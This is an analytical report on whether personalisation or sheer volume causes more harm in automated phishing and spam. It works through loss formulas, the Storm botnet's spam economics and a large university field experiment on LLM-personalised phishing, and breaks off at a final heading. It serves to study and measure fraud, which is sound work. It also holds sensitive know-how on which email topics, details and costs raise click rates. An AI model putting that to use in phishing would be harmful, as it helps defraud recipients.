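# Personalisation or volume: what drives harm from automated deception

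## How personalisation and volume each lead to harm

Automated deception is the use of software to write or send messages that trick people into handing over money, passwords or access. It reaches people by email, text message, phone and social media. By 2019, about half of all property crime, by volume and by value, took place online, according to *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019). Attackers have long been able to do more damage by contacting more people or by tailoring each message to its recipient. Large language models (LLMs), the text-generating AI systems behind chatbots, make both cheaper. The question is which of the two contributes more to real losses.

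In 2011 the networking company Cisco compared a typical mass email campaign with a typical targeted one in its white paper *Email Attacks*, and Network Computing reported the figures. The mass attacker sends a million emails. Filters block most of them, and eight people fall for the rest and lose $2,000 each, or $16,000 in all. The targeted attacker sends a thousand emails, each prepared for its recipient. Only two people fall for them, but they lose $80,000 each. The total is $160,000, ten times the mass campaign's, from a thousandth of the messages. The figures come from a vendor and don't describe two real campaigns, but they are a useful start because they cover each stage from sending the messages to the loss.

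### Phishing and the three degrees of fit

Phishing means sending a deceptive message to get the recipient to click a link, give up a password or pay. Official definitions vary in scope. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, lists several, some limited to email and fake websites and others covering any deception by computer. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which counts complaints from the public, also includes texts and phone calls supposedly from a legitimate company.

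Bulk phishing sends the same message, or trivial variants of it, to many people. Spear phishing adapts the message to its target. *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams* (Heiding, Schneier and Vishwanath, 2024) describes it as exploiting the characteristics and routines of one person.

Business email compromise is a fraud in which the attacker poses as a colleague or supplier to redirect a payment. The FBI's *Business Email Compromise* (2024) describes targets who transfer funds as part of their work, and attackers who often break into a real email account first. The fraud overlaps with spear phishing, which is defined by how the attacker writes the message rather than by the kind of theft. A fraudster could attempt business email compromise by sending one stock invoice to thousands of accounts departments, and much spear phishing aims to steal a password rather than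 redirect a payment.

Messages also differ in how closely they fit the people who receive them, and it helps to keep three degrees apart:

- A generic message could go to anyone, such as a notice about a missed parcel.
- Group tailoring means writing one message to suit a whole group, such as a notice about exam dates for the students of one university.
- Personalisation means writing a message for one named target from facts about that person, such as a note to a student that mentions her supervisor and the subject of her thesis.

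People often treat group tailoring, the middle degree, as if it were personalisation, and this matters when interpreting the evidence. For example, Heiding and colleagues report that 37% of recipients clicked on emails written by the language model GPT-4, in a test with 112 participants. The email they describe offered a gift card to Harvard students, and an attacker could write it without information about any individual.

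A message tailored to a group can fit its readers very well. The *NIST Phish Scale User Guide* (Dawkins and Jacobs, 2023) gives organisations a way to score how hard a phishing email is for people to detect. Part of the score is "premise alignment", meaning how closely the email's story matches its audience's work. The scorer rates four elements from zero to eight: whether the email mimics a workplace process, is relevant to the audience's work, matches current events, and seems to carry consequences if ignored. A fifth rating, for earlier training or warnings, lowers the total. An email about a missed payment would score high on relevance for a finance department even if it named nobody there. Dawkins and Jacobs remark that strong alignment is close to what people often call spear phishing, but the stricter definition used here requires the attacker to use facts about the individual.

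Personalisation varies in degree. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 working adults in the US to judge simulated phishing emails written with four amounts of information. The least informed emails mentioned only the recipient's workplace, which makes them close to group tailoring. The next level added a name and job title, the third added job responsibilities, and the fourth added a coworker and a shared project. Each step raised the average rating for convincingness by 2.4 points out of 100. The participants knew the emails were fake and no link was live, so the ratings reflect opinions, not behaviour. According to their comments, details that matched a person's routine made an email more credible, but wrong or vague details made it more suspicious, so more personal information does not always make an email fit its recipient better.

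### From message to loss

A message causes a loss only if several things happen in turn, and the expected loss from a campaign is the product of five factors:

expected loss = messages sent × share delivered × response rate × conversion × loss per victim

"Expected" has its statistical sense here: the average over many campaigns of the same kind. The factors are as follows.

- Messages sent measures volume, the number of people an attacker contacts, if each person gets one message.
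- Share delivered is the fraction that gets past filters and reaches an inbox.
- Response rate is the fraction of delivered messages that people act on. When the action is a click on a link, this is the click rate.
- Conversion is the fraction of clicks or replies that end in a loss for the target. A person may click and then stop at the password page, or a bank may block the payment.
- Loss per victim is the average amount that each person or firm loses.

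Dawkins and Jacobs calculate click rates by dividing clicks by the number of people sent a message, not the number who received it. The difference between those numbers is usually small in a training exercise, because the organisation lets its own test emails through, but it can be very large in a real attack. Threatpost's *Spam Profits Down, Cybercrooks Flock to Targeted Attacks* reported that in Cisco's targeted campaign, 70% of the people who saw the email opened it and half of those clicked. If a thousand such emails produce only two victims, filters must have stopped about 99 in every 100.

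The formula also helps explain Cisco's tenfold difference. The targeted campaign finds a victim 250 times as often per message sent, and each victim loses 40 times as much. Together these make a factor of 10,000, but the campaign sends only a thousandth as many messages, which leaves a factor of ten. The larger loss per victim is doubtful evidence of better writing. A clever email may persuade someone to make a larger payment, but much of a fortyfold gap probably reflects the choice of richer targets, which is separate from personalising the message even though attackers often do both.

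Two campaigns can cause the same loss in very different ways. The numbers in this example are invented and chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Bulk campaign | Personalised campaign |
|---|---:|---:|
| Messages sent | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Share delivered | 10% | 50% |
| Response rate | 1% | 20% |
| Conversion | 10% | 10% |
| Number of victims | 100 | 10 |
| Loss per victim | $1,000 | $10,000 |
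| Expected loss | $100,000 | $100,000 |

In the bulk campaign, 100,000 messages arrive, 1,000 people respond and 100 of them lose money. In the personalised campaign, 500 messages arrive, 100 people respond and 10 of them lose money. The bulk attacker sends a thousand times as many messages, but the personalised attacker causes the same total loss because the delivery rate is five times as high, the response rate is twenty times as high and each victim loses ten times as much.

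No single factor is the cause of the $100,000. Every factor is necessary, since a zero anywhere makes the whole product zero, and doubling any one of them doubles the loss. There is also no fair way to divide the loss between them, because each factor's share depends on the order in which the changes are counted. Suppose an attacker starts with 1,000 generic messages and the bulk campaign's other rates, for an expected loss of $100. Sending a million messages instead and raising the response rate from 1% to 20% increases the expected loss to $2 million. If the extra messages are counted first, they add about $100,000 and the higher response rate adds $1.9 million. If the higher response rate is counted first, it adds $1,900 and the extra messages add almost $2 million.

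Ratios do not have this problem, because the extra messages multiply the loss by 1,000 and the better response multiplies it by 20 whichever comes first. An experimental result reported in percentage points, the difference between two percentages, does not give the ratio unless the starting rate is also known. Rises in the click rate from 4% to 10% and from 40% to 46% are both six points, but with everything else equal, the first multiplies losses by 2.5 and the second by 1.15.

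It is more useful to ask which factor limits attackers now and which one AI changes most, and evidence can answer both questions. AI can add little to a factor that is already easy to increase or close to its limit. An attacker who can send a million messages for almost nothing gains little from a tool that writes the text faster, but one who spends an hour researching each target may gain a great deal from AI. Researchers call this gain "uplift", meaning how much more an attacker achieves with an AI system than with the best alternative. Uplift is a central concern of dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether an AI system could substantially help someone cause serious harm. In deception, uplift in one factor increases losses only if the other factors do not fall enough to cancel it out.

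### Profit, loss and the cost to everyone else

*Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues, 2012) separates criminals' revenue from victims' losses and the costs to everyone else. Criminal revenue is what criminals take in before expenses. Direct losses are what victims suffer, including stolen money and the time it takes to restore an account. Indirect losses fall on society whether or not a particular attack succeeds, for instance when people lose trust in online banking. Defence costs include filters, training and policing, as well as the nuisance of a filter wrongly discarding an important email. The total cost to society is the sum of direct losses, indirect losses and defence costs, excluding criminal revenue.

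The formula above covers only what people lose when they fall for a message. The attacker's profit is smaller than these losses, because the attacker has to pay for research, writing and sending. In Cisco's comparison, the mass campaign costs $2,000 and the targeted one $10,000, which leaves profits of $14,000 and $150,000. That calculation assumes the criminals receive every dollar their victims lose, but Anderson and colleagues find that criminal revenue is well below direct losses.

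Attackers choose their methods based on profit, while the public cares about victims' losses, and AI can change one without changing the other. If an attacker replaces a human writer with a cheaper LLM but sends the same messages to the same people, profit rises and victims lose no more than before. Losses grow when the savings lead attackers to send more or better messages, or attract new attackers.

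Bulk messages can cost everyone else far more than they earn their senders. Anderson and colleagues describe a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010. It earned its owners about $2.7 million, while the world probably spent more than $1 billion on spam prevention. Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, put the annual cost of spam to American firms and consumers at almost $20 billion, against worldwide revenue of about $200 million for spammers and the merchants they advertised. The ratio is around 100 to 1, and it would be higher if the costs were worldwide too. Much of this spam advertised goods such as counterfeit medicines, so the ratio may not apply to phishing, where the revenue is stolen money.

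These wider harms matter for the comparison because many of them grow with the number of messages, including unanswered ones. In the invented example, both campaigns take $100,000 from their victims, but the bulk campaign also sends 900,000 messages that filters have to stop and 99,000 that reach the inboxes of people who do not respond. The personalised campaign takes ten times as much from each victim but wastes little of anyone else's time.

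### Three views of what AI changes

Heiding and colleagues see cheap personalisation as the new danger. They argue that attackers used to choose between cheap, ineffective bulk phishing and expensive, effective spear phishing, and that full automation makes a personalised message as cheap to send as one in a mass mailing.

Another view is that bulk messaging has always been profitable and still is. Bulk senders made money long before LLMs existed, even though very few people responded. The main effect of AI may therefore be more messages, in more languages and through more channels, and personal detail may add little.

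*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI removes the need to choose between personalisation and volume. Attackers could personalise attacks on a few valuable targets or attack millions of people, but almost never both, because personalisation took human effort. An LLM can supply that effort for each victim. It does not have to be reliable, because if 10% of the attempts fail when the model makes something up, the attacker loses only about 10% of the value.

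Attack counts do not show whether personalisation or volume causes more harm. Francia and colleagues cite an industry group's tally of 1,003,924 phishing attacks in the first quarter of 2025, but they also point out that industry and police sources measure phishing in different ways, and that nobody can reliably tell from them whether attacks are becoming more or less targeted. The FBI's 2025 figures come to an average loss of about $123,000 per complaint of business email compromise and $1,100 per complaint of phishing. This gap can't be attributed to targeting alone, because average losses reflect who the victims are as well as what the attackers wrote.

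In the invented example, an attacker who could send a million messages and keep every rate from the personalised column would cause an expected loss of $100 million, a thousand times that of either campaign. But most of that increase depends on things an LLM does not obviously provide. There may not be a million people within reach who can each lose $10,000, and personal wording may not get a million emails past a filter. With delivery and loss per victim at the bulk campaign's levels, the expected loss is $2 million, still twenty times the original. That increase assumes personalisation raises the response rate from 1% to 20%. If it only doubles the rate, the loss is $200,000, and an attacker could do as much damage by sending the generic message to twice as many people.

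## How bulk spam made money from tiny response rates

For years nobody outside the spam business knew how many people responded to the emails or how much they spent. Joshua Corman of IBM put the income from a single botnet, Storm, at millions of dollars a day. In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) checked by redirecting the links in some of Storm's spam to their own websites and counting what happened at each stage from email to sale.

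### Inside a working botnet

Storm's network of hijacked computers had three layers. At the top, a few master servers, which the owners probably ran directly, gave the orders. At the bottom, infected computers sent the emails. A middle layer, also made up of infected computers, carried orders down and delivery reports up. The researchers let Storm infect eight machines in a controlled environment so that they would join the middle layer. About 76,000 sending computers connected to these machines during the study. The researchers replaced the links in the orders passing through and left almost everything else alone.

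The main campaign advertised an online pharmacy. People who clicked saw a close copy of the real shop, where they could browse and fill a basket, but they got an error page when they tried to check out. The researchers counted each visitor who reached that point as a sale. They removed visits by automated programs, such as those that security companies use to inspect links in spam. These programs made 87% of the non-image requests to the pharmacy site.

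The researchers argued that their method could only reduce harm. The same people would have received the same emails anyway, and the copied sites took no card numbers and installed no malicious software.

### From 350 million emails to 28 sales

The pharmacy campaign ran for 26 days in March and April 2008. The table shows the count at each stage, and that count as a percentage of the previous stage the researchers could count.

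| Stage | Number | Share surviving | One in |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Emails sent | 347,590,389 | | |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 23.8% | 4.2 |
| Placed in an inbox | unknown | | |
| Visits to the pharmacy site | 10,522 | 0.0127% | 7,860 |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | 0.266% | 376 |

The campaign made one sale for every 12.4 million emails, which the project's web summary, CCIED's *Spamalytics*, rounds to one in 12.5 million. Many addresses received the email more than once. The campaign targeted about 214 million different addresses, so it made one sale for every 7.6 million addresses.

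The average order was worth $97.57. With that figure in place of the loss per victim, the formula for expected loss becomes:

347.6 million × 23.8% × 0.0127% × 0.266% × $97.57 ≈ $2,730

Mail servers rejected the largest number of emails, about 265 million, but let about a quarter of the total through. The steepest drop came after that, when only one in 7,860 accepted emails led to a website visit. Filters moved some of the accepted emails to junk folders, and people ignored others that they saw.

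The researchers could not measure how many emails reached inboxes across the whole campaign, but they added test accounts to the Storm botnet's mailing lists. About one pharmacy email in 15,000 reached the inbox at Gmail, one in 58,000 at Yahoo, and none at Hotmail. A commercial filter at the researchers' own department let through one in 760.

These rates give a rough idea of how people behaved. If every recipient had been behind the department's filter, about 455,000 emails would have reached inboxes, and 2.3% of those would have led to a visit. If every filter had been as strict as Gmail's, only 24,000 would have arrived, and almost half would have led to a visit, which is hard to believe. Many of the visitors probably used mail services with weak filters. With no filtering beyond the mail server, the click rate would have been 0.0127%. The true rate among people who found the email in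 their inbox could be anywhere from 0.0127% to a few per cent, so the response rate of one in 12.5 million reflects filtering as much as people's behaviour.

### Two campaigns that did deceive people

Storm's owners also used the network to spread Storm itself. They sent emails claiming that someone had sent the recipient an electronic postcard, with a link to a site that offered software for viewing it. The software actually added the recipient's computer to the botnet. The researchers replaced it with a harmless program that reported back when someone ran it.

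The first of these campaigns sent about 84 million emails, and 316 people ran the program, or one for every 265,000 emails. The second, timed for April Fools' Day, sent about 40 million, and 225 people ran it, or one for every 178,000. Per email, the two campaigns succeeded 47 and 70 times as often as the pharmacy campaign.

Most of that advantage came after people had clicked through to the site. The postcard emails drew only 1.5 times as many visits per email as the pharmacy emails, and the April Fools' emails 2.2 times as many. But about 8% of visitors to the postcard site ran the program, 31 times the share of pharmacy visitors who tried to buy. Opening a free postcard is a much smaller commitment than paying $100 for pills. The April Fools' emails may have drawn more visits than the ordinary postcards because the theme suited the date, but the two campaigns ran weeks apart and the comparison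 was not controlled.

However, each success in the deceptive campaigns was worth far less. *Click Trajectories*, by Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, reports that criminals in 2011 could buy a thousand infected computers for about $200 in Western countries and $5 to $10 in Asia. Even at the Western price, all 541 infections would have been worth $108, little more than one pharmacy order. The price criminals pay each other is a poor measure of the harm to the computers' owners, but it shows that high response and conversion rates can still produce very little money.

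### Why such a low rate could pay

The 28 orders came to $2,731.88, or just over $100 a day. All but one were for male-enhancement products. The researchers estimated that they saw about 1.5% of the botnet, so the whole pharmacy campaign probably took in about $7,000 a day, or $9,500 on days when it was active. At the higher rate, it would have brought in about $3.5 million over a full year.

The estimate is uncertain because it scales up from only 28 people who tried to buy, and nobody knows whether their cards would have worked. A repeat of the campaign could easily have produced 20 or 36 sales by chance. The researchers also warned strongly against applying their rates to other campaigns.

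The campaign's revenue works out at $7.86 per million emails. The sender would have kept only about half, because spammers usually worked on commission for a separate business that ran the shop and shipped the goods. The campaign would have lost money if the sender had hired someone else to send the emails, because that cost a little under $80 per million, about twenty times the sender's share.

The owners of the Storm botnet were probably advertising the pharmacy themselves. The pharmacy emails went to almost the same mix of mail providers as the emails that spread Storm, which only its owners had a reason to send. The researchers guessed that running the botnet cost about as much as employing two or three good programmers. Once the owners had paid for that, sending another million emails cost them almost nothing, so it was worthwhile even for $4.

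Advertising by post shows how much spam's profits depended on the cost of sending. Kanich and colleagues cite a cost of at least $250 per thousand letters and an average response rate of 2.15%. At that price, posting the pharmacy advertisement to the same list would have cost about $87 million.

At these response rates, spammers could afford almost no personalisation. A tenth of a cent of extra work on each email would have added $1,000 per million emails, more than a hundred times the revenue they brought in. Storm's computers already varied each email slightly by filling in templates automatically, so the cost of writing was not holding the owners back. Better writing would have helped them only if it got more emails past filters or persuaded more readers to buy, at almost no extra cost per email.

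### The size of the trade

One campaign on one botnet could not show how large the business was. In *Show Me the Money* (2011), Kanich, Weaver and colleagues estimated the sales of whole pharmacy programmes, the businesses that supplied shops to spammers and paid them commission. They noticed that the programmes numbered their orders in sequence. If a researcher bought something on Monday and again on Friday, the difference between the two order numbers was the number of orders placed in between.

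By this method, seven pharmacy programmes received more than 82,000 orders a month, and three sellers of counterfeit software received over 37,000. These counts are upper limits, because the shops usually issued an order number before the customer's bank had approved the payment. The largest programme, EvaPharmacy, took in an estimated $2.4 million a month, and the seven together about $70 million a year.

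The researchers checked one of these estimates against leaked payment records, which showed that a programme called Rx-Promotion took in $609,000 over 27 days in 2010. Dividing that by the estimated number of orders gives an average of $58 per order, compared with the researchers' independent estimate of $57. They acknowledged that the close match was partly luck, but it suggests that the method gives roughly the right scale.

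The same records show that little of the money was profit. Refunds and disputed payments took about 10% of Rx-Promotion's revenue, and processing fees took another 8.5%. After commissions to the advertisers, 44% remained to cover the drugs, shipping and staff as well as any profit.

Further leaks also pointed to a large but limited trade. In *PharmaLeaks*, McCoy, Pitsillidis and colleagues studied the internal accounts of three programmes, which Krebs on Security (2012) reported had processed more than $170 million of orders over four years. The programmes found customers through manipulated search results and forum advertisements as well as email, so dividing their revenue by the number of emails sent would not give a response rate.

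### What limited volume

Filters, banks and the number of willing buyers limited how much spammers could earn by sending more email, even though each extra email cost almost nothing.

Sending more spam from the same computers lowered the share delivered, because many mail providers refuse email from computers on shared blacklists. Of the Storm computers that reported on their deliveries, 81% appeared on one such list. Half of those added during the study were listed within an hour and a half of receiving orders to send. Storm's owners therefore needed a constant supply of newly infected computers, and the researchers estimated that the postcard campaigns could provide 3,500 to 8,500 a day.

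Spam sellers relied on a small number of banks to process payments. Levchenko and colleagues gathered nearly a billion links from spam over three months in 2010 and traced those for medicines, replica watches and software to 45 sales programmes. They then tried to buy goods from the main programmes. Their card issuer authorised 76 purchases, which went through only 13 banks. Three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the goods when shops were weighted by the amount of spam advertising them.

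Levchenko and colleagues compared the things a spammer needs. A new web address could cost less than a dollar, and website hosting started at about $30 a month. A new account for taking card payments was much harder to get. The researchers found no provider that would open one in under five days, and the providers willing to open one held back part of the money in case of problems. Few banks would knowingly take such customers, and only Visa and Mastercard reached enough Western buyers to be useful.

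Losing a bank therefore did more damage than losing a web address. When a shop cannot take payments, the emails advertising it produce no sales, however many the spammer sends. Rx-Promotion's accounts also suggest this. The programme had trouble processing payments for tightly controlled drugs, and its revenue had often been twice as high when it could sell them freely.

The evidence on how many buyers spammers could find is less direct. Kanich and colleagues obtained records from a server that stored images for EvaPharmacy's shops. Over five days, visitors came from 752,000 internet addresses, but visitors from only 0.5% of these addresses put anything in a basket. People outside the United States, Canada and Western Europe made up 29% of the visitors but chose only 13% of the items. Spammers could easily reach more people in the rest of the world, but those people were less likely to buy.

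Demand also seems to have weakened at some programmes. Orders at GlavMed, one of the largest, were about 20% lower in early 2011 than in 2010, and Rx-Promotion's fell from 385 a day to 227. The cause could be fewer willing buyers, payment trouble or a drop in advertising.

### The cost to everyone else

Rao and Reiley estimated that spam costs Americans almost $20 billion a year. They considered this figure cautious, since other authors often cited $50 billion. They also noted that the cost would be much higher if firms had not invested in filters, which prevented a larger loss of time and attention.

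By a rough calculation, the spam behind one $98 pharmacy order would have cost other people about $5,700. Kanich and colleagues cite an estimate of 120 billion spam emails a day in 2008. If that rate held for a year, Rao and Reiley's $20 billion would come to about $460 per million emails, and one order took 12.4 million emails. The figures come from different years, and the result is an average. One more email adds very little to the cost of a filter that a company already runs. But the sender pays almost none of the $5,700 and has no reason to stop.

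### Customers and victims

The pharmacy figures measure sales rather than fraud. The buyers knew they were ordering drugs from an online shop, and Krebs on Security describes them as looking for medicines that were cheaper, easier to get or more discreet to buy. Most of the shops seem to have delivered. Levchenko and colleagues paid for 56 orders and received 49, and at least two of the others were sent after the researchers had given up their mailbox. A shop that kept the money and sent nothing would have lost repeat customers and, if enough buyers complained to their card companies, its ability to take payments.

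So the $97.57 in the formula is a price that someone chose to pay, which is not the same as a loss. Some customers may still have come to harm that the revenue figures don't measure. A few of EvaPharmacy's visitors picked out drugs for leukaemia or schizophrenia, which are dangerous to take without a doctor.

Like a spammer, a phisher with a botnet can send another million emails for almost nothing but has to get them past filters. Phishers don't need to find buyers, though, only people who believe the message. The postcard campaigns suggest that a much larger share of visitors may accept a free offer than make a purchase, although those visitors only ran a program and did not hand over any money. Phishers who steal passwords also don't need a shop's card-payment account, so closing accounts at three banks would not have stopped them, but they still have to turn the passwords into cash.

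## How much personalisation raised click rates in the largest field experiment

In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) tested personalised and generic phishing emails on 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university. About 10% of people who received an email personalised by an LLM clicked on its link, compared with about 4% of those who received a generic one. Part of that gap reflects differences between the people in the two groups. Among similar people, personalisation multiplied the click rate by roughly 1.5 to 2.1.

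### How the experiment worked

The researchers searched the web for staff email addresses and found public information about 4,010 of the 7,741 employees. The other 3,731 received only generic emails because the researchers had nothing to personalise with. Of these employees, a random half got an email written by a person and the other half got one written by an LLM.

The researchers randomly picked 100 of the 4,010 people with public information to receive emails personalised by hand. They sorted the rest into three groups of similar size by the length of the profile the software had produced for each person. From each group they randomly picked 200 people to receive the generic emails, 100 for each of the two kinds. The remaining 3,310 people received emails personalised by an LLM.

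The automated process searched the web for each person's address, built a profile from the results, and wrote an email based on the profile. The researchers ran small open-source models on their own hardware to do the writing. They read every email before sending it and removed four as inappropriate.

A senior researcher with expertise in phishing wrote the 100 hand-personalised emails from the same kind of public information. The researcher was allowed five minutes to research each person and two minutes to write each email, almost 12 hours in total.

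The hand-written generic email was a password-reset notice for the university's file-sharing service, adapted from a template the university had used in earlier training. The other generic email, which the researchers chose from three drafts by OpenAI's GPT-4o, invited staff to a survey about the university's internal communication. Both emails were tailored to a group, the university's staff, so the experiment compared personalisation with messages that already fitted their audience fairly well. The gain might be larger over a less tailored message, such as a notice about a missed parcel.

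The experiment was part of the university's mandatory security training. A week before the first phishing email, all staff received training material and a warning that an exercise was coming. They were told to delete suspicious emails and not to click on links, even if they guessed that an email was part of the exercise. The phishing emails arrived over two weeks, during working hours. Anyone who clicked saw a page that explained the exercise and did not ask for a password.

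The university also exempted the sending server from its spam filter. About 10% of the emails still failed to arrive, perhaps because some addresses were no longer in use. When the researchers tested the university's commercial filter on their attacks, it flagged only one of 3,949 emails. But they noted that a filter could have blocked the campaign by its sender names once someone recognised the pattern.

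### From 4% to 10%

Czybik and colleagues released a preprint in January 2026, and the final paper in August has the same headline rates. The preprint gives these counts:

| Kind of email | Sent | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Personalised by an LLM | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by hand | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by an LLM | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
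| Generic, written by hand | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

Both versions of the paper give the first rate as 10.0%, which is clicks divided by emails sent. The other three rates are clicks divided by emails delivered, as is every rate in the table.

The size of the gain also depends on which emails are compared. In the paper's main figure, personalised emails, including the hand-written ones, had 2.74 times the click rate of generic emails (354 clicks from 3,276 deliveries, against 144 from 3,653). BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where some of the researchers work, gives 2.4 times in its summary, *AI Goes Phishing*. The summary does not explain the figure, but it matches 10.0% divided by the 4.1% for the hand-written generic email. The LLM-personalised emails alone drew 2.6 times as many clicks per delivery as all generic emails.

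Personalisation cost about three cents an email. Generating emails for all 4,010 people with public information cost about $20 for searches and $100 for computing. The paper's introduction instead gives a budget of $150 for the 3,310 emails sent, or about 4.5 cents each. Each email took about 45 seconds to generate on a single graphics card, compared with seven minutes by hand. The Storm botnet's pharmacy spam earned too little to cover even three cents an email, but a phisher may gain far more from a click.

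### Comparing similar people

Everyone who received a personalised email had information about them online, while 85% of those who received a generic email did not. People with public information clicked on 5.9% of the generic emails delivered to them, and people without it clicked on 3.6%. Some of the second group may have rarely used their accounts. The figure of 2.74 overstates the effect of personalisation because it includes this pre-existing difference between people with and without public information.

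The 600 people with public information who received generic emails are a fairer comparison, because the researchers chose them at random from the same three groups as the people who received LLM-personalised emails. The ratios in the next table, and the ranges and significance tests that follow, are new calculations from the counts in Czybik and colleagues' preprint.

| Email sent to people with public information | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate | Gain from LLM personalisation |
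|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Personalised by an LLM | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% | |
| Generic, written by an LLM | 264 | 18 | 6.8% | 1.5 times |
| Generic, written by hand | 283 | 14 | 4.9% | 2.1 times |
| Both generic emails together | 547 | 32 | 5.9% | 1.8 times |

The ratios are uncertain because only 32 people in the comparison group clicked. A ratio of 1 would mean no gain. The 95% confidence intervals, which allow for chance in who clicked, run from 1.2 to 3.5 for the hand-written generic email and from just under 1 to 2.4 for the LLM's.

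Researchers usually call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. For the gain over the hand-written email, that probability is about 0.3%, which is well within the threshold. For the gain over the LLM's generic email, it is about 6%, which is just outside. The second result depends on whether undelivered emails are counted, because only 88% of the LLM's generic emails arrived, compared with 96% of the personalised ones, for unknown reasons. As a share of emails sent rather than delivered, the click rates are 10.0% for the personalised emails and 6.0% for the LLM's generic ones, and the probability falls to about 3%. With both generic emails combined, the range for the ratio of click rates is 1.2 to 2.5, and the probability is about 0.1%. The personalised emails almost certainly drew more clicks than these two generic ones, but their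 click rate could be anywhere from slightly higher to more than double.

Earlier training exercises at the same university suggest an effect of similar size. In 2024, 5.3% of academic staff clicked on one password email and 7.0% of other staff clicked on another. The 10.4% click rate for LLM-personalised emails is about 1.5 to 2 times those rates, although the exercises took place in a different year and each covered only part of the workforce.

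The gain for a whole campaign is smaller still, because almost half the staff had no public information to use. At the experiment's click rates, generic emails to all 7,741 employees would produce about 326 clicks. Using LLM personalisation wherever possible and generic emails for everyone else would produce about 512, or 1.6 times as many. An attacker could get the same number of clicks by sending generic emails to 57% more people, if the extra people were reachable and equally likely to click.

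### What else differed between the emails

Random selection made the recipients comparable, but the emails differed in more than personal detail. One generic email was about a password and the other about a survey. The personalised emails were mostly about academic matters, such as conference invitations, seminars and offers to collaborate. The software also chose a sender to suit each person. A researcher who clicked on a conference invitation may have responded to the mention of her own work, to the conference or to the supposed organiser.

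The topic of a phishing email alone can make a much bigger difference to click rates than the gap between personalised and generic emails in this experiment. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues studied ten simulated phishing emails sent to more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a Californian healthcare organisation. Each month, they randomly assigned each employee one of the messages. Only 1–2% of recipients clicked on dull messages, while more than 30% clicked on the most effective ones. According to HR Reporter's *Cybersecurity training fails to stop phishing*, 30.8% of employees clicked on a supposed change to the vacation policy, about 17 times the 1.82% who clicked on a request to update their Outlook password. The hand-written generic email at Braunschweig was also a password notice, so a generic email on a more interesting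 topic might have matched the personalised ones.

Significance tests don't solve this problem, because they account only for chance in which people clicked. The experiment used just one generic email of each kind, while each personalised email was different. If the researchers had chosen another of GPT-4o's three drafts as the generic email, the click rate for that group might have been 3% or 12%.

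Some of the differences probably favoured the generic emails. The researchers used a more capable model to write the survey invitation than to write the personalised emails, and they picked the best of three drafts. They did not select among the personalised emails, except to remove the four inappropriate ones.

The comparison between LLM and hand personalisation has fewer of these problems. Both kinds of email used the same public information, the same set of senders and similar topics, yet the hand-written ones drew 2.3 times as many clicks per delivery. With only 99 deliveries, the true rate for the hand-written emails could be from 17% to 34%, but even the bottom of that range is well above the LLM's 10.4%. So how a writer selects and uses personal facts may matter at least as much as whether the email has any. But one expert wrote all 100 of the hand-written emails, and a typical criminal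 might not do as well.

### Why people with the richest profiles clicked least

In this experiment, the people with the longest profiles, which offered the most information for personalisation, were only about half as likely as the others to click on a personalised email. They responded to the generic emails much as everyone else did.

| Length of profile | Clicks on LLM-personalised emails | Clicks on generic emails | Ratio of click rates |
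|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Short | 136 of 1,073 (12.7%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 2.3 |
| Medium | 128 of 1,062 (12.1%) | 12 of 181 (6.6%) | 1.8 |
| Long | 66 of 1,042 (6.3%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 1.2 |

The numbers for the generic emails are small, but they make it unlikely that people with long profiles are more careful about all email. Something about the personalised emails seems to have failed with this group in particular.

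Czybik and colleagues think the models handled long inputs badly. They compared the wording at each step and found that models given more material paraphrased more and drifted further from the source. On a scale from zero to one, the similarity between the web material and the profile was around 0.4 for short profiles, 0.28 for medium ones and 0.2 for long ones. Emails based on long profiles also strayed furthest from the person's main subjects, with 70% sharing almost none of the profile's most frequent words, compared with 65% for short profiles and 62% for medium ones. On this account, the model used the two or three definite facts in a short profile but wrote something vaguer when given a long one.

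A small test from Milan supports the idea that emails get fewer clicks when they don't match the recipient's interests. In *Artificial Scams*, Maroni (2026) sent automatically personalised emails to 28 students. Seven of the 14 whose email matched a real interest clicked, compared with one of the 14 whose email did not.

But the differences in wording look too small to be the whole explanation, and they don't follow the click rates closely enough. Similarity to the source fell more between short and medium profiles than between medium and long ones, yet the click rate barely changed at the first step and halved at the second. The emails reused about 18% of the words in short and medium profiles and 17% of those in long ones. A short email also can't reuse much of a long profile, however well the model writes. Because the researchers recorded clicks anonymously, they did not test whether the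 people who received vaguer emails were the ones who ignored them.

Mistakes may be part of the explanation. The software sometimes mixed up people with similar names, and a longer profile has more room for errors. In Maroni's test, eight of the 23 students whose email used the right name clicked, and none of the five whose email used a wrong name did. With so few students, that split would happen by chance about one time in six. Two students wrote back, one to point out a wrong name and the other a wrong interest.

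Differences between recipients may also affect how they respond to only some kinds of email. University staff with long public profiles are probably more senior on average, and many will be used to conference invitations and offers from strangers. They might ignore those but respond to a password notice as often as anyone else. The experiment can't separate this effect from the models' failings, because the researchers did not vary how much information they used about the same person.

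Francia and colleagues varied the level of personal detail in their survey of US workers and got the opposite result. With each extra level of detail, the odds that a participant would choose to open the link rose by 28%. But the choices were hypothetical, and the emails were based on accurate details that the participants had supplied themselves, which an automatic search might not find. Collecting more data about each target will not necessarily bring an attacker more clicks.

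### Would a real attack do better?

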